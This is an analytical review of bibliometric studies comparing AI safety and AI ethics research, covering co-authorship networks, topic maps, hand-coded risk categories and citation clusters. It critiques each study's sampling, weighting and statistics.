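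The choice of venues probably affects safety research more than ethics research, since the corpus includes two ethics conferences and much safety research appears as preprints or company reports. *What holds AI safety together?*, a separate study of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, maps co-authorship within that field but doesn't measure links to ethics.

Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because researchers in the two fields share themes but write few papers together. They point to separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments. bradleclerc argues that funding sustains the split, noting that a single foundation provided about 60% of external funding for AI safety in 2024, while ethics research drew on universities, governments and progressive foundations. These explanations are plausible, but the co-authorship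 network contains no information about grants or departments. Matching authors to their funders could show whether people with the same kind of funding write together more often than their research topics alone would predict.

### Three proposals for closing the gap

The study's best-supported findings are that authors tend to stay on one side from paper to paper and that the distance between the communities is slightly greater. The evidence is much weaker for the claims that the network is almost completely divided or that a handful of people hold it together. If half of the repeat authors already use both vocabularies, many people may be available to do joint work, and remedies may not need to rely on a few brokers.

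The first of Roytburg and Miller's three proposals is shared benchmarks. Safety researchers usually attack a model to find dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit it for bias. A shared benchmark could require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and to treat groups of people fairly. Developers would then have to face any conflict between the two goals.

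The second proposal is shared venues, with joint conference tracks, workshops and training for doctoral students. Some of these would require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and reviewers from both sides would assess the results. This proposal follows most directly from a study of co-authorship, but it would also be the hardest to evaluate by counting co-authors, because requiring joint papers would raise the count whether or not the researchers combined their methods.

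A third option is for each field to borrow the other's methods. Ethics researchers could audit systems for bias using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Safety researchers could decide which human values an AI system should follow using participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it. This option is the closest to integration in the strict sense, because the borrowed method would change how the research is done. But it does not require a co-author from the other field. If a safety team learned participatory methods from the ethics literature and ran a study on its own, the co-authorship network would show no new link between the communities.

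## Co-authorship across universities, companies and non-profits

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong by two social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It sorts researchers by where they work, whereas Roytburg and Miller sorted them by what they write about. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, including universities, companies and non-profits. The students asked readers to check the list of papers.

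The students picked the papers by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers, then found more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They compared the result with four expert reading lists: LessWrong's "best of" selection on AI safety, recommended materials from CHAI (a research centre at Berkeley), Boaz Barak's Harvard syllabus, and the references in Dan Hendrycks' textbook on AI safety, ethics and society.

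In the network of individuals, academic and company authors form distinct clusters, but over 95% of all authors belong to one connected component, meaning that chains of joint papers link them all. Fewer than 10% of authors have several affiliations across their papers, but they make up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other authors run through a person. Most authors with several affiliations changed jobs in mid-career.

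The students also built a network of institutions, 95.6% of which belong to one connected component. Elite universities are the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but are much less central, which the students interpret as a sign that the companies are insular. The network's assortativity coefficient is 0.087, where 0 would mean random mixing.

### Why almost everyone is connected

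Co-authorship networks in science normally have a single large component. Newman found that the largest component held between 57% and 93% of authors in the seven networks he built. He suggested that the lowest figure, for computer science, was due to a database that covered only part of the field.

That makes 95% surprisingly high for a sample of 200 papers. In a random sample of 200 from the 2,874 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as pure safety, an author with three of those papers would have only about a 1.4% chance of appearing on two or more. Papers are connected only through such repeat authors, so the sample would probably split into many small, unconnected groups.

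The students' sample was not random. When they searched for a prominent researcher and added that person's papers, those papers were already connected by a shared author. A good paper by unknown authors could not enter the corpus this way.

Long author lists also help connect the papers. The corpus has 9.1 authors for every paper, against 3.2 in Roytburg and Miller's, and one repeat author can connect a whole team to the network. Connecting all 200 papers would take only 199 repeat appearances, for instance by 199 people with two papers each. The other 1,616 authors, 89% of the total, could each have written a single paper and never worked with anyone outside that team. The 95% figure is therefore compatible with a field in which most people have very little contact with other groups.

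### Papers with many authors

The students weighted each link by 1/√(n−1), where n is the number of authors on the paper, so that links from papers with more authors count for less. They called this Newman's weighting, but Newman's paper uses 1/(n−1), without the square root. He reasoned that a scientist with n−1 co-authors divides their time among them, and so knows each one 1/(n−1) times as well as they would know a sole co-author.

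For a ten-author paper, each link has a weight of 1/3 under the students' formula and 1/9 under Newman's. Each author has nine such links, which add up to 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Newman's version always adds up to 1, so an author's total weight is simply the number of papers they have written with others. Under the students' version, the total grows with the size of the team:

| Authors on the paper | Link weight, students | Link weight, Newman | Total per author, students | Total per author, Newman |
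|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7 | 1 |

Co-authoring one 50-author paper therefore counts as much as co-authoring seven two-author papers. The students wanted to stop papers with many authors from dominating the network, but the square root only partly prevents this.

The weights don't affect the size of the largest component. They could affect who appears central, depending on whether the students used them to calculate betweenness, which their description of the method doesn't specify. Newman turned weights into distances by taking the inverse, so two people on a ten-author paper are nine units apart. Under the students' formula they would be three units apart, and more of the shortest paths would run through large teams. In Newman's data, experimental physicists, who work in big groups, dominated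 the ranking by unweighted distance but not the ranking by weighted distance. One theorist with only three collaborators ranked fifth among about 8,000 in his specialty once the weights were included.

### Authors with several affiliations

The students' most interesting claim is that a small group of people with several affiliations keeps the field connected. But their two percentages seem inconsistent at first sight. They report that 10% of all authors have several affiliations, and that 60% of those above the 75th percentile do. A quarter of all authors should lie above the 75th percentile, and 60% of a quarter is 15% of all authors, which is more than 10%.

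Both figures can be right only if fewer than one author in six is above the threshold. The likely reason is that many authors have a betweenness of zero. An author with one paper in the corpus always does, because their co-authors are all linked to each other and no shortest path goes through that author. If more than three quarters of the authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the authors above it are all those with a nonzero score.

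This matters because the students compare having a non-zero betweenness with having different affiliations on different papers, and an author needs at least two papers for either. Suppose 300 of the 1,815 authors have several papers, all 300 have a non-zero score, and 181 of them changed affiliation during the eleven years. People with several affiliations would then be just under 10% of all authors and just over 60% of the central ones, as in the post, even though changing affiliation made no one central.

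The students add that the over-representation remains at every threshold they tried. That would happen anyway, because the highest scores tend to go to people with many papers, who have had more chances to list a second employer. A fairer test would compare the betweenness of authors who moved and authors who stayed, matched by number of papers. The students may well be right that movers connect universities and companies, but the published percentages can't establish it.

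Co-authorship networks in other fields also commonly depend on a few people. In the physics archive that Newman studied, on average 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator.

### Are the companies insular?

Links in the institution network connect two different institutions, so a paper written within one institution adds none. If a company publishes nine papers on its own and a tenth with a university, only the tenth adds a link. All of the company's links then cross sectors, although 90% of its papers are internal. If the companies are as insular as the students think, the 0.087 figure leaves out much of that insularity.

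It is also unclear what the 0.087 measures, because the students do not name the attribute they used. If it was the type of institution, the value means universities, companies and non-profits choose outside partners with little regard to type. If it was the number of links, which is also common, the value means well-connected institutions are slightly more likely to work with each other, and it does not measure collaboration between sectors. The first reading fits the students' argument better, but it fits poorly with their description of dense clusters of the same type.

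The ranking of universities above companies also depends on the weights. The students weight the link between two institutions on a paper by ln(1 + ab), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. The link gets 3.26 if each institution has five authors, 2.30 if one has nine and the other has one, and 0.69 if each has one. Larger teams therefore count for more, and the formula does not reduce the weight when many institutions share a paper. A university that joins one paper with 29 other institutions gains 29 links, while a company that writes ten papers with ten different universities gains ten. The students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives a high score to those whose partners score highly, and so favours members of large groups. A simpler check on the companies would be the share of their papers with at least one outside author.

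Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, commented that he thought 200 papers was quite a small number. He asked whether the students had included the roughly 185 papers with contributions from MATS, or those from similar programmes such as SPAR, LASR and Pivotal. He estimated that adding every paper these organisations list would bring in 400 to 500 papers, many of them new to the corpus. Kidd has an interest in seeing fellowships counted, but he also knows this part of the field well.

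His point affects the results because fellowships draw their mentors from other institutions. The MATS mentors named in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Kidd, include researchers at Redwood Research, Goodfire, Anthropic and DeepMind. If a doctoral student spends a summer at MATS with a mentor from DeepMind and gives her university as her affiliation, the network links the university to DeepMind but omits MATS, the non-profit that brought the two together. In their reply, the students accepted that this could inflate the centrality of universities and promised to check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other ties to fellowships.

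Other reporting suggests the effect may be large. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. It also quotes Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, who doubts that academic computer science is set up to train frontier models. Universities could still be central in a network of joint papers while much of the training and computing power is elsewhere.

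Another commenter suggested repeating the analysis on a much larger and less selective set of papers. The students agreed that this was an important check and plan to do it eventually. They had considered fixed criteria from the start, but feared that keywords would distort the picture of a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. That fear is reasonable, since the keyword search in Roytburg and Miller's study returned many irrelevant papers, but selecting papers by hand also distorts the picture.

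### The field as a trading zone

The students conclude that AI safety is more a trading zone, where groups with different aims and ways of working cooperate without merging, than a unified field. They say institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy. They argue that neither a fully unified field nor separate communities that merely overlapped would be expected to show clusters of similar institutions joined by links across sectors.

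It is doubtful that co-authorship patterns show how integrated AI safety research is. People in any field tend to write with colleagues at their own institution, so even a unified field would have clusters. Two separate communities would also be joined by co-authorship links across sectors if a few people moved from one to the other.

A career move can also look like an exchange between institutions. The Foresight Institute's profile *Samuel Bowman* describes a New York University professor on long-term leave who works on technical safety at Anthropic and led an alignment research group at the university from 2022 to 2024. If a researcher in his position keeps writing with former students, the network gains links between a university and a company. These links may reflect a working group that continued after a change of employer rather than a new agreement between the institutions. The students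 believe that the sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy, but co-authorship gives some evidence about knowledge and almost none about the other three. For example, if a company lends a university its computers, co-authorship data do not show it unless one of the company's employees is a co-author.

A comparison with another field would help show whether the pattern is unusual. Thieser, one of the two students, wrote in the comments that they wanted one and had considered another area of computer science or blockchain mechanism design, which also has close ties to industry. A reader had proposed AI capabilities research, which Thieser found richer but less useful as an outside check.

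The students have since developed the idea in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper scheduled for a sociology conference in August 2026. It combines the collaboration network with a study of safety experiments and another of job advertisements. According to the abstract, researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and commercial worlds, and the field's ambiguities are productive rather than signs of immaturity. The abstract adds governments to the trading partners but gives no new figures. Neither the full paper nor the updated network the students promised seems to have been published.

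### Sector and discipline

Co-authors from a university and a company work in different sectors but may have the same training. If a machine-learning professor at Berkeley writes a paper with a former classmate who now works at OpenAI, the paper crosses sectors but stays within one discipline. If a philosopher and a computer scientist at the same university write a paper together, it crosses disciplines but adds no link to the network of institutions. An assortativity of zero between sectors, even if measured perfectly, would therefore be compatible with a field made up entirely of computer scientists. It would also be compatible with the finding that 83.1% of links stay within safety or ethics, because one study groups people by sector and the other by whether they work on safety or ethics.

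Technical safety may have further internal divisions that neither study measures. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Toward safety case inspired basic research* thought that the technical approaches had developed mostly in isolation from each other.

The same 200 papers could provide some evidence about disciplines if someone labelled each author by the subject of their doctorate or by their publications outside the corpus. Affiliations alone would not be enough, because university affiliations often name a department but company affiliations rarely do.

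In the comments on the students' post, josh l suggested adding citations and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one paper in the corpus, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Even after heavy filtering, these would be a much larger set than the canon. Thieser replied that she and her colleague had seriously considered citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. They also thought citations were harder to interpret than joint papers. They chose co-authorship because they wanted to study collaboration, not influence.

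## Topic maps of safety and ethics papers

People who never write together may still work on the same problems, and a map of topics can reveal this.

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) ran an unsupervised analysis of writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and obtained five clusters, one of which was governance. The alignment literature therefore includes some policy work, but a map of that literature alone cannot show how close it is to AI ethics.

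In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) mapped mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or training. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. Snowball sampling from 11 influential papers added 117 more, and 383 remained after screening.

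They then drew a graph linking terms that occur in the same title or abstract, and it has four clusters. The largest covers the human and social reasons for safety work, with terms for trust, accountability and assurance. The others cover safe reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error without letting it do damage), supervised learning, and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model.

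Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take the clusters as evidence that AI safety extends older kinds of safety engineering and covers much more than existential risk. The search terms make that result more likely. "Robust" brings in work on noisy data, and noise and outliers were the most common of the review's eight types of risk. Screening removed papers that stated no need for safe AI, but a search for "oversight" or "catastrophe" would have produced a different map. The review also leaves out online forums such as LessWrong, where much discussion of existential risk takes place.

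### Putting both fields on one map

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared safety with ethics directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), analysing 3,555 papers they had collected by July 2025. They released a first version in March 2026 and a substantially revised one in October.

For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of AIES (833 papers) and FAccT (942 papers) since 2018. They found no equivalent conferences for safety, so they started from the papers in their earlier review and added work from 35 sources, most of them laboratories and research institutes. This gave 1,780 safety papers, including preprints. The sources include Anthropic, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a robotics laboratory at Princeton.

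A paper's field in this study therefore depends on the source it was collected from. A 2025 AIES paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability counts as ethics, although its subject is one of the main topics in safety research. A paper on legal liability from the Centre for the Governance of AI would count as safety. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords, so the two studies may assign the same paper to different fields.

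Sorting papers by source avoids a circular comparison, because papers sorted by vocabulary would be bound to differ in vocabulary. But any contrast between the corpora may partly reflect differences between two conferences and a group of laboratories.

### Which words set the fields apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began with term graphs like the one in their earlier review. They also used BERTopic, a topic model that turns each title and abstract into a vector, groups nearby vectors, and labels each group with words unusually common in it. These maps helped them draft lists of risks and remedies, but they judged the maps too coarse to support findings. Their results come from comparing words and vectors and from reading abstracts.

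To compare words, they calculated how much more frequent each one was in one corpus than in the other. The plain ratio is unreliable for rare words, so they also took account of its variance. Apart from a small correction for words that are missing from one corpus, the score for a word w is approximately

$$z_w \approx \frac{\ln\left(f_{w,E}/f_{w,S}\right)}{\sqrt{1/y_{w,E} + 1/y_{w,S}}}$$

where $y_{w,E}$ and $y_{w,S}$ are the number of times the word occurs in the ethics and safety corpora, and $f_{w,E}$ and $f_{w,S}$ are its shares of all words in them. Suppose the corpora are equally long. A word with 90 uses in ethics and 10 in safety scores 6.6. A word with 9 uses and 1 use has the same ratio but scores only 2.1, because a few papers could account for the difference.

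The most distinctive vocabulary looks like this:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | racial disparity, injustice, lack of recourse, facial recognition | catastrophic risk, bugs, out-of-distribution errors, backdoors |
| Remedies | participatory methods, intersectional fairness, institutional transparency | sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis, unlearning, chain-of-thought monitoring |

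Recourse is a person's ability to get an automated decision changed, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis are ways of studying what happens inside a neural network. Overall, the ethics terms describe what deployed systems do to people, while the safety terms describe the models themselves.

This fits what researchers in both fields report about their work. However, the method is designed to find differences, and it would find some between almost any two sets of papers, including those from AIES and FAccT. It also can't measure how much vocabulary the fields share. "Fairness" would stand out here in any case, since it is in FAccT's full name.

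### Seven shared risks

Hand coding shows the overlap better. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed about 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then labelled every paper twice from its title and abstract, choosing up to three categories each time. The annotator could use only the list for the paper's own field in the first round but could choose from both lists in the second, so an ethics paper could then receive a safety category.

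The first round shows how concentrated ethics research is. The annotator applied "bias in automated decision-making" 843 times across 1,775 papers, while the most common safety risk, "suboptimal modeling choices", came up 282 times. Some risks appear almost entirely in one field: worker surveillance, environmental inequity and data collected without consent in ethics papers, and agents that tamper with their own rewards, systems that improve themselves and collusion between AI systems in safety papers.

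The second round provides the evidence of overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted how often a paper from one field received a category from the other field's list, and discuss the seven most frequent kinds of overlap. These include a lack of interpretability, misspecified system requirements, and flawed or irreproducible benchmarks. They also find that both fields are concerned with inadequate governance. They cut off the ranking at seven, so the fields may share other risks.

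The count also depends on near-duplicate categories in the two lists. The ethics list has "unreliability of AI benchmarks" and "reproducibility crisis in AI research", while the safety list has "benchmark inflation and reproduction crises". If a FAccT paper shows that test questions have leaked into training data, the annotator could reasonably choose any of the three, but the paper counts as evidence of overlap only if the annotator chooses the safety category. Merging the duplicates before counting papers from each field would avoid this problem.

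Even a correct match may hide a difference in meaning. Ethics papers on interpretability are mostly about people who receive no explanation of an automated decision, or one they cannot act on. For example, a rejected loan applicant might need to know that paying off a credit card would change the result. Safety papers more often try to find the internal mechanism that produced an output, so that engineers can monitor or control it. Neither the applicant nor the engineer would get much use from the other's explanation.

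Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also find common ground: both safety and ethics researchers want explanations that lead people to trust a system as much as its abilities justify. They also cite ethics papers on whether opaque internal representations produce unfair results, a question researchers would need some of the safety field's tools to answer.

### Remedies in common

The table makes a similar comparison between the lists of remedies, pairing categories that cover roughly the same subject and giving the number of times the annotator used each. The counts seem to come from the first round, when the annotator could assign each paper only categories from its own field.

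| Ethics category | Uses | Safety category | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| External and internal audits | 153 | Risk assessments and audits | 150 |
| Human preference and value elicitation | 114 | Reward modelling for human values | 122 |
| Constitutional AI | 12 | Constitutional and rule-based reward modelling | 9 |
| Applied mechanistic interpretability | 78 | Mechanistic interpretability (ten categories) | 526 |
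| Adversarial robustness | 28 | Adversarial training | 131 |
| Detecting and resisting distribution shift | 13 | Out-of-distribution generalisation | 217 |
| Machine unlearning | 1 | Unlearning of unsafe information or behaviour | 20 |

Audits and research into what people value are similarly common in safety and ethics papers. Work on how models behave under attack or on unfamiliar data is much more common in safety. The shared topics don't match exactly, since an ethics researcher may learn people's values by asking them and a safety researcher by training a model on their choices. Still, the fields overlap most where a remedy requires a judgement about what AI systems should do, and least where it requires changes to the model.

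All these figures depend on one person's decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh shuffled the papers and categories to reduce bias, but they acknowledge that they did not compare the labels with an independent annotator's. Someone who had not written the lists might distinguish an "audit" from an "impact assessment" differently. The differences between 13 and 217 and between 1 and 20 would probably remain if a second annotator labeled the papers, but 153 and 150 might no longer be nearly equal.

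### Are safety papers moving towards ethics?

The most striking claim in the first version was that the two literatures may be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh represented each paper as a vector and made three comparisons for each year of publication:

- the average similarity between that year's ethics papers and that year's safety papers
- the average similarity of that year's ethics papers to the mean of all safety papers
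- the average similarity of that year's safety papers to the mean of all ethics papers

Similarity between the fields rose over time. Safety papers moved towards the ethics mean, but ethics papers did not move towards safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggested that safety research may be becoming more like ethics research. In the text, they gave the direction of the trend but not its size, and reported no significance test. They moved this analysis to the supplement in the revised version.

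A rise in average similarity does not by itself mean that two fields are converging. If all vectors have length one, the average similarity between m ethics papers $e_i$ and n safety papers $s_j$ is

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_i \cdot s_j = \bar{e}\cdot\bar{s} = \lVert\bar{e}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{s}\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\bar{e}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the mean vectors of the two fields and θ is the angle between them. The fields come closer in subject when θ shrinks. But the average also rises when either mean vector gets longer, which happens when the papers within a field become more alike. The square of a mean vector's length is the average similarity among that field's own papers.

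Some invented numbers show the difference:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within ethics | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average similarity within safety | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average similarity between the fields | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| cos θ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Similarity between safety and ethics papers has risen by half, but the angle between the two fields has not changed. Papers in both fields now cover a narrower range of subjects, and an ethics paper is still half as similar to a safety paper as to another ethics paper. The narrowing could easily have happened as researchers in both fields turned to language models.

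The same effect could explain why only safety papers moved. Safety papers' average similarity to the ethics mean also rises if they become more like one another. Safety papers in the corpus once covered many separate technical subjects, such as classifiers for noisy data, robot control and reinforcement learning. If many later papers concentrated on language models while ethics research stayed as varied as before, only the safety line would rise.

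Changes in the corpus could have a similar effect. The database search for the earlier review ended in November 2023 and favoured engineering papers. The later safety papers come from the laboratories, institutes and individuals that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added, some of whom study policy or the social effects of AI. Suppose that engineering papers always have a similarity of 0.10 to the ethics mean, and papers on language models and policy 0.30. If engineering papers fall from 70% of the safety corpus to 20%, the average rises from 0.16 to 0.26, and this apparent convergence comes entirely from how the papers were gathered.

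Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise another possibility, that generative AI tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. This could only matter for recent years, since few researchers wrote with such tools before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It should also bring ethics papers closer to the safety mean, unless the tools' style is closer to that of ethics papers. The movement was one-sided, which suggests that writing tools are not the whole explanation.

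Because the data and code are public, other researchers could test the claim of semantic convergence. They could report similarity within each field as well as between the fields, and limit the analysis to sources that published throughout the period. They could also add a comparison group, such as computer vision papers from the same years. If those papers moved towards the mean of the ethics papers just as quickly, the trend would have little to do with safety research in particular. Until someone makes these checks, the claim is plausible but weakly supported.

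### Four modes of engagement

Similar wording in safety and ethics papers doesn't show whether researchers in one field pay attention to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore describe four ways of responding to the tension between safety and ethics. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they do not address its arguments. In compartmentalized coexistence, both sides share a venue or a document but keep their agendas separate. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together.

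Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that each mode has its uses. Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative. Disengagement lets researchers continue technical work, and coexistence helps build broad coalitions. They favour bridging for shared problems but do not claim that the communities or their moral outlooks should merge, since trying to merge them might suppress legitimate disagreement.

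The modes are combinations of two scores. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, read the full text of each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on both scales. An integration score of 4 requires a joint problem definition, method or governance proposal, which comes close to integration in the strict sense. Nineteen papers had no full text online, leaving 3,536:

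| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from the ethics corpus. One dismisses worries about loss of control as "extremely premature". The safety corpus contains 38 of the 59 bridging papers.

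A study by Huang and colleagues would score high on one scale and low on the other. They held a public deliberation on how a language model should behave and used the result to align the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class the study as coexistence because it combines methods from both fields but engages very little with the main concerns of safety research. It would be a good example of integration under the National Academies' definition, since a paper can use another field's methods without discussing that field.

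The 95.4% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tension, but their scoring counts any paper that doesn't mention it. A mathematician's proof of a bound on classification error would count as disengaged, even though the mathematician has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. Under the instructions given to the model, using the other field's topics or methods doesn't count as engagement either. Most papers in any discipline probably don't discuss a neighbouring discipline's positions, and the study has no comparison, such as language-processing papers that discuss computer vision, to show whether 95.4% is unusually high.

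The small categories are also uncertain. Human annotators checked 272 papers, and their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. The annotators had seen the model's reasons, which may have influenced them. The disengaged group is so large that if 2% of it belonged elsewhere, the other modes would be missing about 67 papers, more than are now classed as bridging. Direct engagement would still be rare, but the exact balance between the three small groups might change.

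### Where the engaged papers meet

Papers that engage with the other field tend to be about values. Normative and moral reasoning appears as a remedy in 18 of the 59 bridging papers (31%) and 10 of the 32 confrontational ones (31%), compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, a way of training AI systems on human preferences, is also over-represented in both groups. Bridging papers typically use a safety technique to answer an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers argue that no technique can combine conflicting values into a single target.

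Technical robustness is a remedy in 20% of disengaged papers but in none of the 59 bridging papers, where the same rate would give about 12. The pattern is similar but weaker for fairness. Papers in the three engaged or integrated groups mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but propose fairness methods less often. These differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but they fit the idea that researchers in each field find it easier to acknowledge the other field's concerns than to use its technical methods.

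Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model code the 163 papers outside the disengaged group for the risks and remedies they discuss. The most common theme was whether the evidence for a safety claim is good enough, which came up in 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. In ethics, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann find that a probe designed to detect truthfulness inside a model may respond to something else, such as whether a sentence contains "not". Both groups question whether a test measures what researchers think it does, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a joint account of this problem as the largest opportunity to bridge the two fields.

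A second opportunity is to study safeguards that interfere with one another. Weidinger and colleagues note that some methods for reducing toxic language make a model more biased against marginalised groups. Neither field can find the best compromise by testing only for its own kind of harm. The safety of many AI systems acting together has received even less joint attention, with only six papers in the group.

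Across all the codes, the papers endorse the risk or remedy in question 71% of the time and reject it 1.4% of the time. This suggests broad agreement on the particular risks and remedies coded, but a paper can endorse a risk while objecting to how the other field studies it.

### Similar topics without references

Based on the model's classification of the full texts, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field or its literature. Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers refer to it without engaging with it, usually only in passing.

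Yet many of these papers deal with the other field's subjects. When the annotator could choose from both lists, 17% of the categories for disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those for disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list. Random choice would have given about half, so these papers still lean strongly towards their own field's problems. The shares from the other list were 39% and 61% for bridging papers, and 30% and 57% for confrontational papers. Critics of the other field may therefore write about its topics nearly as much as people who want to cooperate with it.

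Safety and ethics papers can share topics without citing each other. If a widely used language model has a new flaw, a FAccT team may study how the flaw affects job applicants while a safety laboratory looks for its cause inside the model. Their abstracts will contain many of the same words because they describe the same system, even if neither team has read the other's work. Each may then have to rediscover what the other already knows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of this kind of reinvention, in which a concept from one field reappears in the other without a citation.

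The figures for references are only a preliminary measure of citation between the fields. The model labeled each paper yes or no, so a single passing mention of ethics counts as much as fifty references to FAccT papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not count individual citations or compare the total with the number expected by chance.

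## Citation maps and database counts of AI safety research

The Map of Science, built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, maps the world's research literature by who cites whom. It covers far more papers than anyone could label by hand. In principle, it could show whether safety research forms one field and how much that field and others cite each other.

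### How the Map forms clusters

CSET uses an algorithm to divide a citation network into clusters, so that papers tend to have more links inside their own cluster than outside it. Suppose twenty papers on stickers that make an image classifier misread a stop sign cite one another and the same few earlier papers. The algorithm will tend to put them in one cluster, even if some use the term "adversarial example" and others use "evasion attack".

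CSET then draws the clusters as dots on a plane, placing those that often cite each other close together. The positions are approximate because a flat map cannot preserve every cluster's distance to thousands of others. Two neighbouring dots may have few direct citations between them, so anyone measuring exchange between fields needs the underlying citation counts.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes tools built on CSET's data, now offers the Map to the public. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the Map has nearly 92,000 clusters, and its algorithm now uses the similarity of titles and abstracts as well as citations. Two clusters can therefore be neighbours because their papers use the same words, even if those papers never cite each other. This may produce better topics, but it mixes textual similarity with citation, and a study of integration needs to keep them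 separate.

### Eight safety clusters

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used the earlier version of the Map, based on citations alone, to look for technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one.

They first found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their safety keywords. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster, they cut the list to 13. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The final eight clusters contained 15,197 papers in total, less than 1% of the papers in all AI clusters.

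| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The estimates for reward learning are inconsistent. For two of its three clusters, the main text gives 81% and 62%, while the appendix gives 56% and 59%.

Toner and Acharya did not report how often papers in one cluster cited papers in another, so their study does not measure exchange between the three areas. The areas fall into different clusters, but this is only weak evidence of separation, because the algorithm divides any large literature. For example, it split robustness research into three clusters, although all three include work on adversarial examples.

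All three reward-learning clusters are in human-robot interaction research, and their most cited work is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya thought much of this research had little to do with safety and aimed, for example, to make robots more responsive to individual users. Reward learning is therefore close to robotics, but perhaps only because safety researchers took up a topic that roboticists were already studying.

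A ninth cluster did not qualify because fewer than half of its 1,268 papers were about AI in the technical sense. It mixes philosophy, futurism and general writing on AI risk with a little technical work. Its most cited publication is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems* was meant for engineers, but the algorithm grouped it with Kurzweil and Bostrom instead of with papers on robustness or reward learning. This suggests that in the 2010s many of the papers citing it were general discussions of AI risk. Engineers may still have cited it, since a paper can have many links outside its cluster.

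The selection rules also removed the clusters where integration was most likely. Among the five clusters that failed the 40% test, one combined interpretability with data visualisation, another dealt with robot movements that people can anticipate, and a third overlapped with language processing. Toner and Acharya estimated that these five clusters held roughly 530 relevant papers. Selecting only clusters with a high concentration of safety papers makes the field look more self-contained than it is.

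### What ETO counts as safety

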